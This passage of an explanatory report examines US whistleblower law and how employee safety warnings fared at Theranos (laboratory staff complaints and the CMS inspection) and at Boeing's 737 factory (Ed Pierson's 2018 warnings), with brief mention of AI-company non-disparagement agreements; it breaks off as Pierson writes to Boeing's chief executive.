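# Employee warnings before industrial failures: Theranos, Boeing, BP Alaska and the AI companies

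## Where an employee's safety warning can go, and what the law protects

An employee safety warning is a statement by a current or former employee that a product, plant or practice endangers people, property or the environment. People who give such warnings usually work close to the fault. A laboratory associate sees which control samples fail, and a corrosion inspector knows how thin a pipe wall has become, long before an outsider could find out.

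Staff at Theranos, a blood-testing company in California, complained to laboratory regulators in 2014 and 2015. A production manager at Boeing's 737 factory warned his superiors in 2018, the year of the first of two fatal 737 MAX crashes. Corrosion workers at BP's Prudhoe Bay oilfield in Alaska raised concerns in the years before a pipeline there leaked in 2006. Since 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies have also given warnings, mostly about harms that have not yet happened.

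The public knows the three older cases because a failure followed, so they can't be used to judge how often warnings prove right. That would require counting every warning employees gave over some period, including those about plants that ran without trouble, and seeing how many came true. Reporters seldom cover warnings that no failure followed, and warnings that managers acted on tend to go unnoticed because the accident never happened. After a disaster, lawyers and journalists also search old emails for someone who predicted it, and in a company with tens of thousands of employees, somebody has probably complained about something. Each case therefore needs a check on whether the fault the employee described is the one investigators later found had caused the failure.

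### The route from supervisor to press

Most warnings start with the employee's immediate supervisor, though no law fixes the order in which an employee must raise a concern, and people skip steps. A supervisor can stop a job, order a second inspection or pass the matter up. But the supervisor is often responsible for the schedule that the warning would delay, and also writes the employee's performance review. In most of the United States, employment is at-will by default, which means an employer may dismiss someone "for any reason or for no reason" (*Lugo v. Boeing Company*, U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina, 2020). Retaliation (dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit, the loss of pay already earned) is therefore lawful unless a statute or court-made exception forbids it.

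Some employees go further and refuse the work. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Pipeline Safety Improvement Act* (2022), a manual from the federal agency that investigates retaliation complaints, describes a welder who refused to weld a rusted length of gas pipe. The law protected him when he first refused, but not when he kept refusing after a responsible manager had looked into the hazard, found the pipe safe and adequately explained why.

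A senior executive can do things a supervisor can't, such as delay a product or pay for an unbudgeted repair. But an employee who writes to an executive bypasses their supervisor and usually gives their own name, and the executive may pass the letter to the managers the employee is criticising.

Many large companies also run a hotline, an ethics office or an ombudsman. These can take a concern in confidence and investigate it, but the investigators work for the company and can usually only recommend a remedy. Anonymity also gives little protection when only four people had access to the data. William Hobek, a quality manager at Boeing in South Carolina, alleged that the company fired him after he reported quality and safety concerns to his supervisors and then to its ethics department. In November 2020 the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8408* (2020) proposed that safety management systems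 in aviation include a confidential way for employees to report hazards without punishment.

The board of directors, the last internal channel, can replace the chief executive or hire outside investigators. But ordinary employees rarely have a way to reach it, and directors mostly see what executives choose to show them. An employee who does reach the board has bypassed all of management and has few allies left if the directors side with the chief executive.

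Outside the company, a warning usually goes to a regulator, which, unlike a colleague, can enter the site, demand records, impose fines and, in some industries, suspend the certificate the business needs to operate. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates clinical laboratories, working through state agencies. Anyone, including laboratory staff, may complain anonymously, according to CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) Laboratory Complaints*, but the agency may then be unable to ask follow-up questions or report the outcome. The New York State Department of Health's *Facility Complaint Form* (2024) says that names will be kept confidential, but that officials may have to share details with the laboratory that may make the complainant easier to identify.

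Legislators can call witnesses, obtain documents, question the regulator in public and change the law, but they cannot directly make an operational change such as closing a particular valve. An employee who briefs a legislator's staff privately may keep their name out of the press, but testifying at a hearing makes it permanently public.

Journalists have no power to inspect anything or compel anyone to answer, but their reporting sometimes prompts an inactive regulator or board to act. Employees have the least legal protection when they go to the press, because the federal laws for aviation and pipeline workers protect reports to the employer or the federal government and do not mention the press. In 2021 the laboratory company PerkinElmer sued a former manager of California's state COVID-19 testing laboratory who had spoken on camera, according to CBS13's *PerkinElmer Sues Whistleblower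 After Allegations About Troubled CA COVID Testing Lab*. Sources had told the station that managers ignored their earlier complaints. PerkinElmer alleged that the former manager had breached a confidentiality agreement, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Doctor Among 25 Whistleblowers Sued in California COVID-19 Lab Scandal*.

One such suit can silence many more employees than the one it names. Investigators use the term "chilled atmosphere" when people keep concerns to themselves because they fear retaliation. Warnings then fail at the first step, because the supervisor never hears about the fault.

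### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement, forbids an employee from disclosing the company's non-public information. Employees commonly sign one when they are hired. Most of what it covers is ordinary, such as designs, customer lists and source code, but it also covers unpublished error rates.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based only on public facts. It would stop an employee from saying that a published inspection report shows a badly run laboratory, which a confidentiality agreement alone would allow. Companies often offer departing employees money to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI tied the agreement to equity that employees had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, risked losing nearly $2 million of that equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a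 lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company backed down after press coverage.

Both kinds of agreement are weaker than they look to the people who sign them. Under a California appeal court's 2005 decision in *Greka Integrated v. Lowrey*, an employee who reports illegal conduct to a government agency probably does not breach a non-disclosure agreement, according to Dhillon Law Group's *Whistleblowing after Signing a Non-Disclosure Agreement*. Because that protection is not certain, an employee who receives a threatening letter must pay for legal advice. The court's reasoning also does not cover talking to a reporter.

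### Reports of illegal acts and reports of danger

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect reports that somebody broke a rule, while far fewer protect reports that something is dangerous. In heavily regulated industries, the two kinds of report often overlap. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform* (2026), a mistaken report still counts if the employee sincerely believed there was a violation and a reasonable person with the same training could have believed it too. The employee doesn't have to name the regulation, but the report must be specific enough for someone to investigate.

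Laws that protect only reports of legal violations can leave an employee unprotected when a practice is dangerous but lawful, or when no regulator has written a rule for it yet. Another standard protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that in federal law this standard covers only government employees. They single out New York as an exception among the states, which usually protect only reports of legal violations. The gap most affects AI company employees, whose fears often concern things that no statute forbids.

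Suppose a factory manager reports that exhausted crews are working out of sequence and will eventually make a serious mistake. If the overtime breaks a rule, or inspectors are signing for work they did not check, the manager is reporting a violation. If the paperwork is in order and the manager simply thinks the pace is unsafe, legal protection depends on whether a judge decides that the concern relates to a regulation.

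### What protected three workers

The table sets out the main laws that a worker in each of the three older industries could have relied on, as they stood at the time.

| Worker | Law | What it protected | What it left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical laboratory worker in California, 2014 | CLIA (federal); Labor Code section 1102.5 (state) | CLIA gave a route for complaints. The Labor Code barred retaliation for reporting suspected illegality to an agency or, from January 2014, a superior | CLIA had no ban on retaliation. Neither law covered a lawful danger or a report to the press |
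| Aircraft factory manager, 2018 | AIR21, before its 2020 extension | Reports of suspected breaches of air safety rules to the employer or federal government | The text did not name manufacturers. Lawful dangers and the press |
| Oilfield pipeline worker, 2004 | Pipeline Safety Improvement Act of 2002 | Reports of suspected breaches to the employer or federal government, refusal of illegal work, testimony to Congress | Many rural gathering lines and production facilities. Lawful dangers and the press |

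CLIA, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, sets standards for laboratories that test human samples. CMS invites people to report faults including falsified records and cheating in proficiency testing. In this testing, a laboratory analyses samples of known content as it would patients' samples, and an outside body grades the results. Employees in California had to rely on state law for protection against their employers. *This is not a race* (Tillett, 2018) explains that section 1102.5 covers reports of unlawful conduct and refusals to take part in it. Its coverage of reports made inside the company was new in 2014. In *Tansi A. Casillas v. Central California Faculty Medical Group, Inc*, a jury awarded $631,200 to a woman whose employer had dismissed her after she internally reported suspected breaches of Medicare and respiratory care rules. The employer appealed, arguing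 that the 2013 wording did not cover internal complaints.

The federal False Claims Act also forbids retaliation, but only against people trying to stop false claims on government money. It helps a laboratory worker if the bad tests are billed to Medicare. Rogal (2021), in *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal*, examined these laws together from the position of a Theranos whistleblower and found the protections "neither readily accessible nor certain". That seems fair, since an employee in her twenties would have had to work out on her own how the laws fit together.

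Aviation had its own statute, known as AIR21 after the 2000 act that created it. The version printed in the U.S. Code (2015), which still applied in 2018, forbade retaliation by an "air carrier", meaning an airline, or by a contractor performing safety-sensitive functions for one. It was unclear whether this covered aircraft manufacturers. According to a case digest by the U.S. Department of Labor (2021), OSHA dismissed a complaint against the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier because it was not an air carrier, an administrative judge then let the case go forward, and the parties settled in 2016 without a final answer.

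Boeing's workers did have some protection before 2020, though. In *Hobek v. Boeing Company* (2017), a federal judge in South Carolina dismissed Hobek's state-law claim for wrongful termination, at Boeing's request, partly because AIR21 already gave him a remedy. This reading helped the employer as much as the worker, because AIR21 allows only 90 days to complain, and under this reading a worker who misses the deadline cannot fall back on the state claim. Carlos Lugo, a Boeing inspector, lost his job in November 2018 and sued in September 2019, long after the 90 days had passed. The same court dismissed his claim on the same ground as Hobek's. A South Carolina trial court's rulings also do not bind judges in Washington state, where Boeing builds the 737.

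On 27 December 2020, after both MAX crashes, Congress amended the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* so that it clearly covers any holder of a federal certificate to design or produce aircraft, along with the holder's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Employees still have 90 days to file a complaint, and the Act still protects only reports of violations.

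As written, the pipeline statute gives employees more protection than AIR21. U.S. Congress' *Pipeline Safety Improvement of 2002* (2002) gives them 180 days to complain, covers contractors' employees, and expressly protects testimony before Congress, which AIR21 does not mention. A company that broke it in 2004 faced a civil penalty of at most $1,000 per violation, in addition to whatever it owed the worker.

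The procedure is much the same under both statutes. The worker files with the Department of Labor and must show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer can then avoid liability only by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A worker who wins gets the job back, with back pay and damages. Investigators are supposed to finish within 60 days. John Barnett, a quality manager on Boeing's 787, filed under AIR21 in January 2017. His amended complaint, *Barnett v. Boeing 2021 AIR 00007 First Amended Complaint* (2024), has a 2021 docket number.

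The harder question for an oilfield worker in 2004 was whether federal pipeline law covered the pipe. OSHA lists "unabated pipeline corrosion", the kind of problem found at Prudhoe Bay, among the concerns that can qualify for protection. But the law exempts many of the rural gathering lines that carry oil from the wells, as well as onshore production facilities. A company that works only on unregulated lines generally falls outside the whistleblower provision. Even at a covered company, a worker who reported corrosion on an exempt line might not have been able to point to a federal pipeline rule the company was breaking.

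## Theranos: two complaints to laboratory regulators, 2014 and 2015

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, and promised to run the full range of laboratory blood tests on a few drops from a finger prick. The company began offering tests to the public in late 2013, mostly through sites inside Walgreens pharmacies, and investors eventually valued it at $9 billion. By 2015 it offered more than 240 tests, according to Carreyrou's *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2015).

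Theranos used its own analyser, the Edison, for very few of its tests. A former senior employee told Carreyrou that the Edison ran 15 types of test in December 2014. The company later put the total at 12, according to Managed Care. Theranos ran the rest on machines bought from companies such as Siemens, and did not tell the public how much of its testing they did.

Some Theranos scientists had objected before the launch. Several resigned in 2013 because the company was about to test patients with unreliable devices, according to *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023), the prosecutors' summary of the evidence at Holmes's trial. Holmes answered that she had made a promise to Walgreens and had little choice.

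### What the laboratory staff could see

A laboratory checks its analysers with control materials, which contain a known amount of the substance the test measures. If a control reading falls outside a set range, the laboratory should not report patients' results from that machine until someone has found and fixed the cause. Erika Cheung, a recent graduate, ran patients' samples on the Edison from October 2013 to April 2014. She told the jury that its quality controls failed at alarming rates.

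Cheung also testified that staff would delete up to two of six data points to get the result they wanted, according to BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*. As an invented example, suppose a control has a true value of 100, the laboratory accepts an average between 85 and 115, and the machine gives readings of 96, 99, 101, 104, 140 and 152. The average is just over 115, so the control fails. Deleting the two highest readings brings the average to exactly 100, so the machine appears perfectly accurate even though a third of its readings were badly wrong.

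According to MassDevice, Holmes's lawyer got Cheung to acknowledge that these checks used control materials, not patients' blood. That is a weak objection, because quality control needs a sample whose contents are already known. The lawyer's better point was that Cheung held a junior position. Federal rules allowed her to do only simple tasks, and a physician and managers with doctorates supervised her. She could see readings fail and disappear, but she could not have known everything her superiors had done about them.

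Tyler Shultz joined Theranos full-time in September 2013, right after finishing a biology degree at Stanford. His team had to document how accurate each Edison test was before the laboratory used it on patients. According to KQED, he found that results varied widely when he retested the same blood, and he said the company routinely omitted outliers from its validation reports.

### How a validation report can hide error

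A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people it correctly identifies. One Theranos report listed a sensitivity of 95% for an Edison test for a sexually transmitted disease. Shultz looked up the two sets of experiments behind the report and found sensitivities of 65% and 80%, according to a later *Journal* profile by Carreyrou, which Daily Messenger (2016) reposted. The profile did not name the disease, but it was probably syphilis, since Shultz has described problems with the syphilis test in his talks.

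A test with 95% sensitivity misses 50 of every 1,000 infected people. At 80% it misses 200, and at 65%, 350. A doctor who believed the report would tell infected patients they were healthy four to seven times as often as expected.

Discarding data can produce a gap of that size only if someone discards most of the infected samples the machine missed. Suppose the laboratory tests 100 samples from infected people and the machine detects 65. To report a detection rate of 95%, someone would have to throw out about 32 of the 35 misses, leaving 65 correct results out of 68. If the machine detected 80, they would have to throw out 16 of the 20 misses.

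Holmes sent Shultz to the vice-president for biostatistics, who told him that further tests had resolved the ambiguous results. Retesting unclear samples is legitimate, but the 95% figure would then apply to patients only if the laboratory also retested their unclear samples, and the report should have explained this.

The syphilis test also gave false positives. Shultz told a Dallas audience in 2025 that when his team tried it on themselves, more than 20% tested positive without having the disease (Smith, 2025, *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal*). He said Theranos validated the test anyway. He did not give the size of the team, so the percentage may be rough. If it were right, and 10 in every 10,000 customers had syphilis, about 2,000 healthy people among them would test positive.

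### Proficiency samples and the question to New York

Proficiency testing should have exposed errors like these to outsiders. Graders compare a laboratory's results on test samples with those of similar laboratories, and federal rules require staff to test the samples with the methods they routinely use for patients. If a laboratory runs the samples on a better machine, its score does not reflect the accuracy of the machine it uses for patients.

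In early 2014 Theranos split some of its proficiency samples and ran one part on the Edison and the other on commercial instruments. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a prostate cancer marker. Senior laboratory employees took both sets of results to Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president, and one asked which set to report.

Balwani replied, copying Holmes, that he was "extremely irritated and frustrated by folks with no legal background" taking legal positions. He added that the samples should never have been run on the Edison. Former employees told Carreyrou that Balwani then ordered staff to report only the results from commercial instruments. They said the laboratory was still using the Edison for patients who needed those four tests.

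Theranos's general counsel replied that the company had its own "alternative assessment procedures" for the Edison. No other laboratory had the device, so it had no peer group for comparison, and she said that preservatives in proficiency samples could distort its readings. The company had run the leftover samples only as an experiment. The argument is reasonable, since a grade based on comparison means little without a peer group. But it depends on Theranos having actually carried out its alternative checks, which CMS looked into in 2015.

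In March 2014 Shultz wrote to New York State's public-health laboratory under the name Colin Ramirez and described what the company was doing. Stephanie Shulman, who directed the state's programme for evaluating clinical laboratories, answered that the practice would violate state and federal requirements and sounded like "a form of PT cheating". She referred him to the investigations unit. Her answer relied on his description, as she had not seen the company's records.

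New York received a formal complaint in April 2014 and forwarded it to CMS, as the state's health department later confirmed to Carreyrou. There is no sign that the state did anything more, and the laboratory was in Newark, California. CMS also seems to have been slow to act. According to Nusca (2016), the laboratory was inspected in December 2013 and not again until September 2015, about 17 months after the complaint.

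### The email to Holmes and the appeal to the board

KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* recounts that Shultz emailed Holmes under his own name on 11 April 2014, complaining that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality-control checks. He said in 2025 that other people had lost their jobs after raising concerns, but he thought Holmes couldn't do that to him. He had reason to think so, because his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the board, and Tyler regarded Holmes as something of a mentor.

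Holmes forwarded the email to Balwani, who belittled Shultz's grasp of mathematics and laboratory science. Balwani wrote that he would already have punished anyone else for the email's tone, and had spent time on it only because of Shultz's grandfather. The *Journal* profile dates Shultz's resignation to the day Balwani replied, while Dark Daily (2022) dates it to the day after Shultz sent his email. As he was leaving the building, his mother phoned to say that Holmes had just called George Shultz to warn him that his grandson would "lose" if he pursued a vendetta.

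Tyler went straight to the office of his grandfather, George Shultz. Shultz had an assistant copy Balwani's email and lock it in a safe, but he seemed to doubt the story. Cheung testified that she and Tyler also spoke to him together and that he brushed off their concerns, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*.

George Shultz had been hearing a different account of the company. Smith reports that he told his grandson that medevac helicopters in Afghanistan were carrying Theranos devices and that the company ran all its tests on its own devices. James Mattis, the general who had overseen US operations in the region and later joined the board, told the jury that the military had never used the device to treat soldiers in the field. If Shultz believed what he had been told about Afghanistan, he had little reason to trust his 23-year-old grandson's view of some control samples.

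### The laboratory director

Adam Rosendorff directed the clinical laboratory from April 2013 to November 2014. Under CLIA the director is responsible for the accuracy of the results, so he had authority that Shultz and Cheung lacked. He testified that he raised growing concerns about the Edison with Holmes and Balwani, and decided that they cared "more about PR and fundraising than about patient care". He resigned because he felt pressure to vouch for results he did not trust. Before he left, he took steps to preserve evidence and considered how best to reveal what was going on.

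Rosendorff became a source for the *Journal*. Carreyrou later told NPR that he could not have broken the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung, according to BTPM (2022). Rosendorff's testimony should be treated with some caution because he ran the laboratory during part of the period that CMS later criticised and had an interest in showing that management had overruled him. Holmes's lawyers cross-examined him for four days.

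Theranos replaced Rosendorff with Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist. Colthurst and colleagues write that Dhawan visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours for the company in a year. By resigning, Rosendorff avoided having to sign results he doubted, but the laboratory was left with a director who was rarely there.

### Legal pressure on former staff

Carreyrou began investigating in early 2015. By May, Balwani had named Tyler, Erika and Adam to Holmes as the likely sources, and she replied, "I know." Theranos then threatened all three with lawsuits.

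George Shultz asked his grandson Tyler to sign a one-page confidentiality agreement to reassure the company. When Tyler said he would, he learned that two lawyers from Boies, Schiller & Flexner were waiting upstairs. They came down with a temporary restraining order, a notice to appear in court and a letter accusing him of leaking trade secrets. They pressed him to admit that he had talked to the *Journal*. George protested that he had not agreed to this. Tyler refused to admit anything, and his grandparents showed the lawyers out, according to Carreyrou's profile.

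He never signed. By late 2016 he and his parents had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, and his parents had discussed selling their house. He said that private investigators had followed him. He and his grandfather communicated mostly through lawyers, and he stayed away from George Shultz's 95th birthday party, which Holmes attended. Tyler Shultz filed a claim for a whistleblower award with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but in May 2025 he still did not know whether he would receive one.

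According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), a man waited in a car all day at Cheung's new workplace to hand her a letter from David Boies, the firm's best-known partner, accusing her of stealing trade secrets. Theranos also went to doctors and patients who had talked to Carreyrou and asked them to sign statements that he had misrepresented them. Two signed and one refused.

Current employees had reason to keep quiet too. Shultz said in a talk, reported in Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*, that Theranos had once sued a group of former employees and emailed the whole company about it. Such an email helps discourage employees from speaking up without threatening anyone by name. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had been "aggressive" towards the *Journal*'s sources and said she regretted it.

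### Cheung's complaint and the inspection

Cheung began talking to federal laboratory regulators around the time the letter arrived. Reuters' *U.S. health regulators probe Theranos complaints* (2015) reported that CMS received a complaint in September 2015 from a former employee, who said managers had told staff to keep testing patients on the company's devices despite accuracy problems. The complaint covered 2013 and 2014, when the devices were giving "radically different" results, according to Weiss's *Health Regulators Are Investigating Theranos’s Blood Test Technology* (2015). Neither report named the complainant, but Cheung later testified that she had filed a complaint with the regulators who went on to investigate.

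CMS inspectors arrived the same month. Prosecutors said the visit was unannounced, while Theranos called it "scheduled". CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company's owners and laboratory director, calls it a "recertification and complaint survey", meaning that it combined a routine renewal with an investigation of a complaint. During the visit, Holmes and Balwani texted each other that it was going badly and that they should pray. The inspectors finished on site on 20 November and received the last documents on 23 December.

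The inspectors could not watch the Edison in use because Theranos had stopped using it in late June. They had to rely on its records, which showed frequent quality-control failures. In October 2014, 29% of the Edison's quality-control checks were out of range, according to Fortune (2016). If the laboratory used the common limit of two standard deviations from the average, chance alone would put about 5% out of range. BioSpace's *Federal Report Reveals Theranos Devices Often Failed Accuracy Requirements* reported that an Edison test for testosterone failed 87% of its checks in February 2015.

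On 25 January 2016 CMS told Theranos that the laboratory had broken five of the main conditions for certification. One breach, in haematology, put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the agency's term for a fault that has caused serious harm or is likely to. Theranos replied on 12 February. CMS accepted two items in the reply and rejected the rest as incomplete or unsupported. It complained repeatedly that the company had listed patients who needed corrected reports without showing that it had sent any.

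In March CMS proposed revoking the laboratory's certificate, fining it $10,000 a day and barring its owners from running any laboratory for at least two years. The agency revoked the certificate in July 2016, according to RAPS, and barred Holmes for two years.

In February 2016, Theranos proposed to void Edison results only from periods when repeated control readings varied by more than 30% (the standard deviation as a share of the average). Kingshuk Das, whom Holmes had hired as laboratory director in December, pointed out to her that the Edison was finding, in women, prostate markers that only men should have. She offered explanations that prosecutors called implausible. By May, Theranos had voided every Edison result from 2014 and 2015 and sent out tens of thousands of corrected results, some from other machines, according to *Theranos Has Thrown Out Two Years of Blood-Test Results* (Huddleston,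 2016).

### Comparing the complaints with the inspection

In January 2016 Theranos published a list of allegations and said CMS had made no finding on any of them. The list included cheating in proficiency testing, deleting quality-control data and instructing staff to keep testing patients. The table compares what Shultz and Cheung alleged with what CMS cited.

| Allegation | What CMS cited | Match |
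|---|---|---|
| The Edison often failed quality control (Shultz to Holmes; Cheung to CMS) | Repeated control failures in 2014 and 2015 | Yes, but in later months |
| Managers had staff test patients despite known problems (Cheung to CMS) | The laboratory reported patients' results on days when controls had failed | Yes on the practice; no finding on who ordered it |
| The laboratory manipulated proficiency testing (Shultz to New York) | It did not follow its own alternative procedure for the Theranos device | Partial; no finding of cheating |
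| Staff deleted data to pass quality control (Cheung's testimony) | It had no quality-control procedure for the Edison 3.5 before 15 May 2014 | Unconfirmed |
| Validation reports overstated accuracy (Shultz to Holmes) | It did not follow its own validation plan for Edison tests | Partial |

Theranos's list was accurate, but it left out that some of CMS's findings came close to the allegations. CMS found that the laboratory had reported patient results on days when controls failed, which is what endangered patients, though it did not say that managers had ordered staff to keep testing.

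Theranos had defended its proficiency testing by pointing to its alternative procedure. CMS found that the laboratory had not followed that procedure for the Edison, and Theranos gave no explanation. This undercuts the defence but doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive the graders, as "cheating" implies. Shulman's email remains the strongest official support for Shultz's allegation, but it was based only on his account.

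The missing quality-control procedure may help explain why CMS made no finding on deleted data. Shultz and Cheung both left in April 2014, so the Edison 3.5 had no such procedure throughout their time there. Theranos ran controls but could not show CMS what rules it had used to decide how many to run or which readings to accept. An inspector would have struggled to show that deleting a reading broke an unwritten rule.

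Shultz's complaint about validation has more support than the company's list suggests, although none of this evidence concerns the particular report he had checked. For one hormone test, the laboratory began testing patients on 28 July 2014, but its director did not approve the validation report until 19 September 2015, almost 14 months later. The protocol that inspectors saw allowed repeated readings to vary by no more than 15%, or 20% near the limits of detection. Theranos sent CMS figures for this variation that ranged from 18.7% to 63.8%. If a sample's true value were 100, about two-thirds of readings would fall between 85 and 115 with 15% variation, and between about 36 and 164 with 63.8%.

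The quality-control records that CMS discussed came from July and October 2014 and from February to June 2015, after Shultz and Cheung had both left. The records show that the Edison had the kind of fault the two had described, and that it persisted, but they can't confirm particular incidents from early 2014. According to Colthurst and colleagues, Holmes conceded at trial that the inspection report vindicated the quality-control concerns Shultz and Cheung had raised.

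The most urgent finding, of immediate jeopardy, covered haematology, including a blood-clotting test that the laboratory ran on a Siemens machine, and the failures affected 81 patients (Groden, 2016, *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality*). The published accounts of the two complaints do not mention the clotting test. Inspectors also found unqualified staff and freezers at the wrong temperature (KFF Health News, *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*). Sten Westgard, a specialist in laboratory quality control, called the inspectors' report "as bad an inspection report as I have ever seen" (Westgard, 2016).

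The criminal case had even less to do with laboratory work. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and the evidence included inflated revenue forecasts and reports to which she had added drug companies' logos. Cheung and Shultz could not have seen most of this evidence in their jobs, though they knew how little the Edison could do. A federal appeals court upheld Holmes's and Balwani's convictions in February 2025 in *USA v. Holmes*, an opinion by Judge Nguyen (2025), and upheld them again when it amended the opinion that December.

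### What brought the inspectors, and what they looked at

A laboratory's CLIA certificate lasts two years. Since the previous inspection was in December 2013, another was due around the end of 2015 whether or not anyone complained. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had already inspected Theranos by then, from 25 August to 16 September 2015, according to FDAnews' *Theranos, Inc* (2015). Cheung's complaint therefore probably made no difference to whether CMS came that winter, though it may have brought the visit forward by a few months.

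The complaint probably mattered more for what the inspectors examined. Prosecutors say that in 2013 Holmes steered regulators along a route through the building that passed only commercial machines. By autumn 2015 Theranos had retired the Edison, so an inspector on a routine visit might reasonably have concentrated on the equipment still in use. The complaint about the Edison gave the inspectors a reason to ask for its old records. Without those records, CMS would probably still have found the clotting-test failures and threatened to revoke the laboratory's certificate, but Theranos might not have voided two years of Edison results.

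The press contributed before Carreyrou's first article appeared on 15 October. The article came several weeks after the inspectors arrived, so it cannot have prompted their visit, but he had been interviewing former employees for months, and Cheung spoke to him before she went to CMS. The article was published more than three months before CMS sent Theranos its findings, and it reached people who would never read an inspection report. Several trial witnesses described it as pivotal in their understanding of what the company's device could do.

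## Boeing: Ed Pierson's warnings about the 737 factory, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

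Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing built both planes. In June 2018 he asked the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because he was worried about exhausted workers and assembly mistakes. He knew nothing about the design of MCAS. Aratani and Duncan made this distinction in *Former Boeing manager in Renton warned about 737 Max problems*, but anyone who read only the headline could easily think he had foreseen the fault that brought the planes down.

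### What Pierson could see

Pierson had served 30 years in the US Navy and its reserve, where he commanded a squadron. He joined Boeing in 2008, worked in flight testing, and moved to Renton in 2015. There he coordinated production with the engineering, quality and supply departments, and helped prepare the reports that tracked the factory's performance. He therefore knew more about the factory as a whole than a mechanic working on one section of a wing.

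In early 2018 suppliers began delivering parts late, including fuselages and engines. When a part is missing, crews have to install it later, often in a different place from the one where they have the right tools and stands. Boeing calls this out-of-sequence work. By June, 38 unfinished planes stood outside the factory. In his testimony to Congress on 11 December 2019, Pierson (2019), in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, gave these figures:

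| Measure | What Pierson reported for 2018 |
|---|---|
| Jobs behind schedule | More than ten times the normal number |
| Planes leaving the factory on time | Often under 10% |
| Planned overtime | More than double |
| Recorded quality defects | Up by more than 30% |
| Planned output | Up from 47 to 52 planes a month in June, with 57 planned for 2019 |

The output target rose by about 11%, so extra planes alone can't explain the 30% rise in defects. That figure also includes only the defects that somebody caught. Pierson said that inspectors had a backlog and that too few worked at weekends, so they may also have missed more defects. He was particularly worried about wiring. Workers were finding cut, pinched and chafed wires, and he knew that a badly installed wire can occasionally send false data to a plane's systems without failing completely.

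Managers had also replaced the short daily meetings, where crews told each other what they had finished, with one large meeting per shift. At these meetings, executives questioned junior managers about delays in front of a hundred or more colleagues. Hundreds of handwritten sticky notes covered the walls of the room. Pierson saw crews start their shifts without knowing which jobs the previous shift had completed.

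These figures come from Pierson, but other evidence also suggests that the factory was struggling. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's 18-month investigation, cites a *Seattle Times* article from September 2018. The newspaper found that the factory was about 26,600 jobs behind on 30 August and about 31,000 behind a week later. Some employees had worked nine weekends in a row. Some crews had asked for a pause to catch up, but managers had refused because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price. Regulators could therefore have learned about the conditions in Renton from the newspaper seven weeks before the first crash, though not about Pierson's warning.

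### The email and the meeting with the head of the 737 programme

On 9 June 2018, 142 days before the Lion Air crash, Pierson skipped several levels of management and emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. He wrote that the workforce was exhausted, and that tired people under pressure to meet the schedule were bypassing established procedures, sometimes without realising it. He feared they would build hazards into the planes, and said he was hesitant about putting his own family on one. He recommended stopping the production line until crews had finished the unfinished planes outside.

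Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before the schedule and that Boeing was trying to give people time off. He did not respond to the idea of stopping the line. A month later, Pierson asked for a meeting and got one on 18 July.

According to Pierson, Campbell said at the meeting that he couldn't stop the line. Pierson answered that he had seen the military halt operations over smaller safety problems, and Campbell said, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Only Pierson has described this exchange in public, but he repeated the remark in an email to Boeing's lawyers ten months before he testified, and Boeing didn't dispute it in its public reply to his testimony.

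Pierson also asked for an engineering and quality review to find out whether Boeing needed to warn any airlines about planes it had already delivered. He says Campbell agreed, and Pierson confirmed this by email the next day. Campbell replied that he was already taking action, but did not say what he was doing. Pierson never found out whether anyone carried out the review.

He retired voluntarily on 1 August, several years earlier than planned, because he thought Boeing was not taking the problems seriously. He has not said that Boeing retaliated against him. Lion Air took delivery of its plane on 13 August. By the time it crashed, his warning had reached one senior executive and the few colleagues he had shown the emails.

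### Letters to the chief executive and the board

Pierson immediately feared that the factory had contributed to the crash. Indonesian investigators did not mention production in their preliminary report, and in early December Pierson began calling Boeing's communications office to ask which employees were supporting the investigation. Nobody connected him with those employees. On 14 December another new MAX, belonging to Norwegian Air, made an emergency landing in Iran because of an engine problem. Five days later Pierson wrote to Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive.

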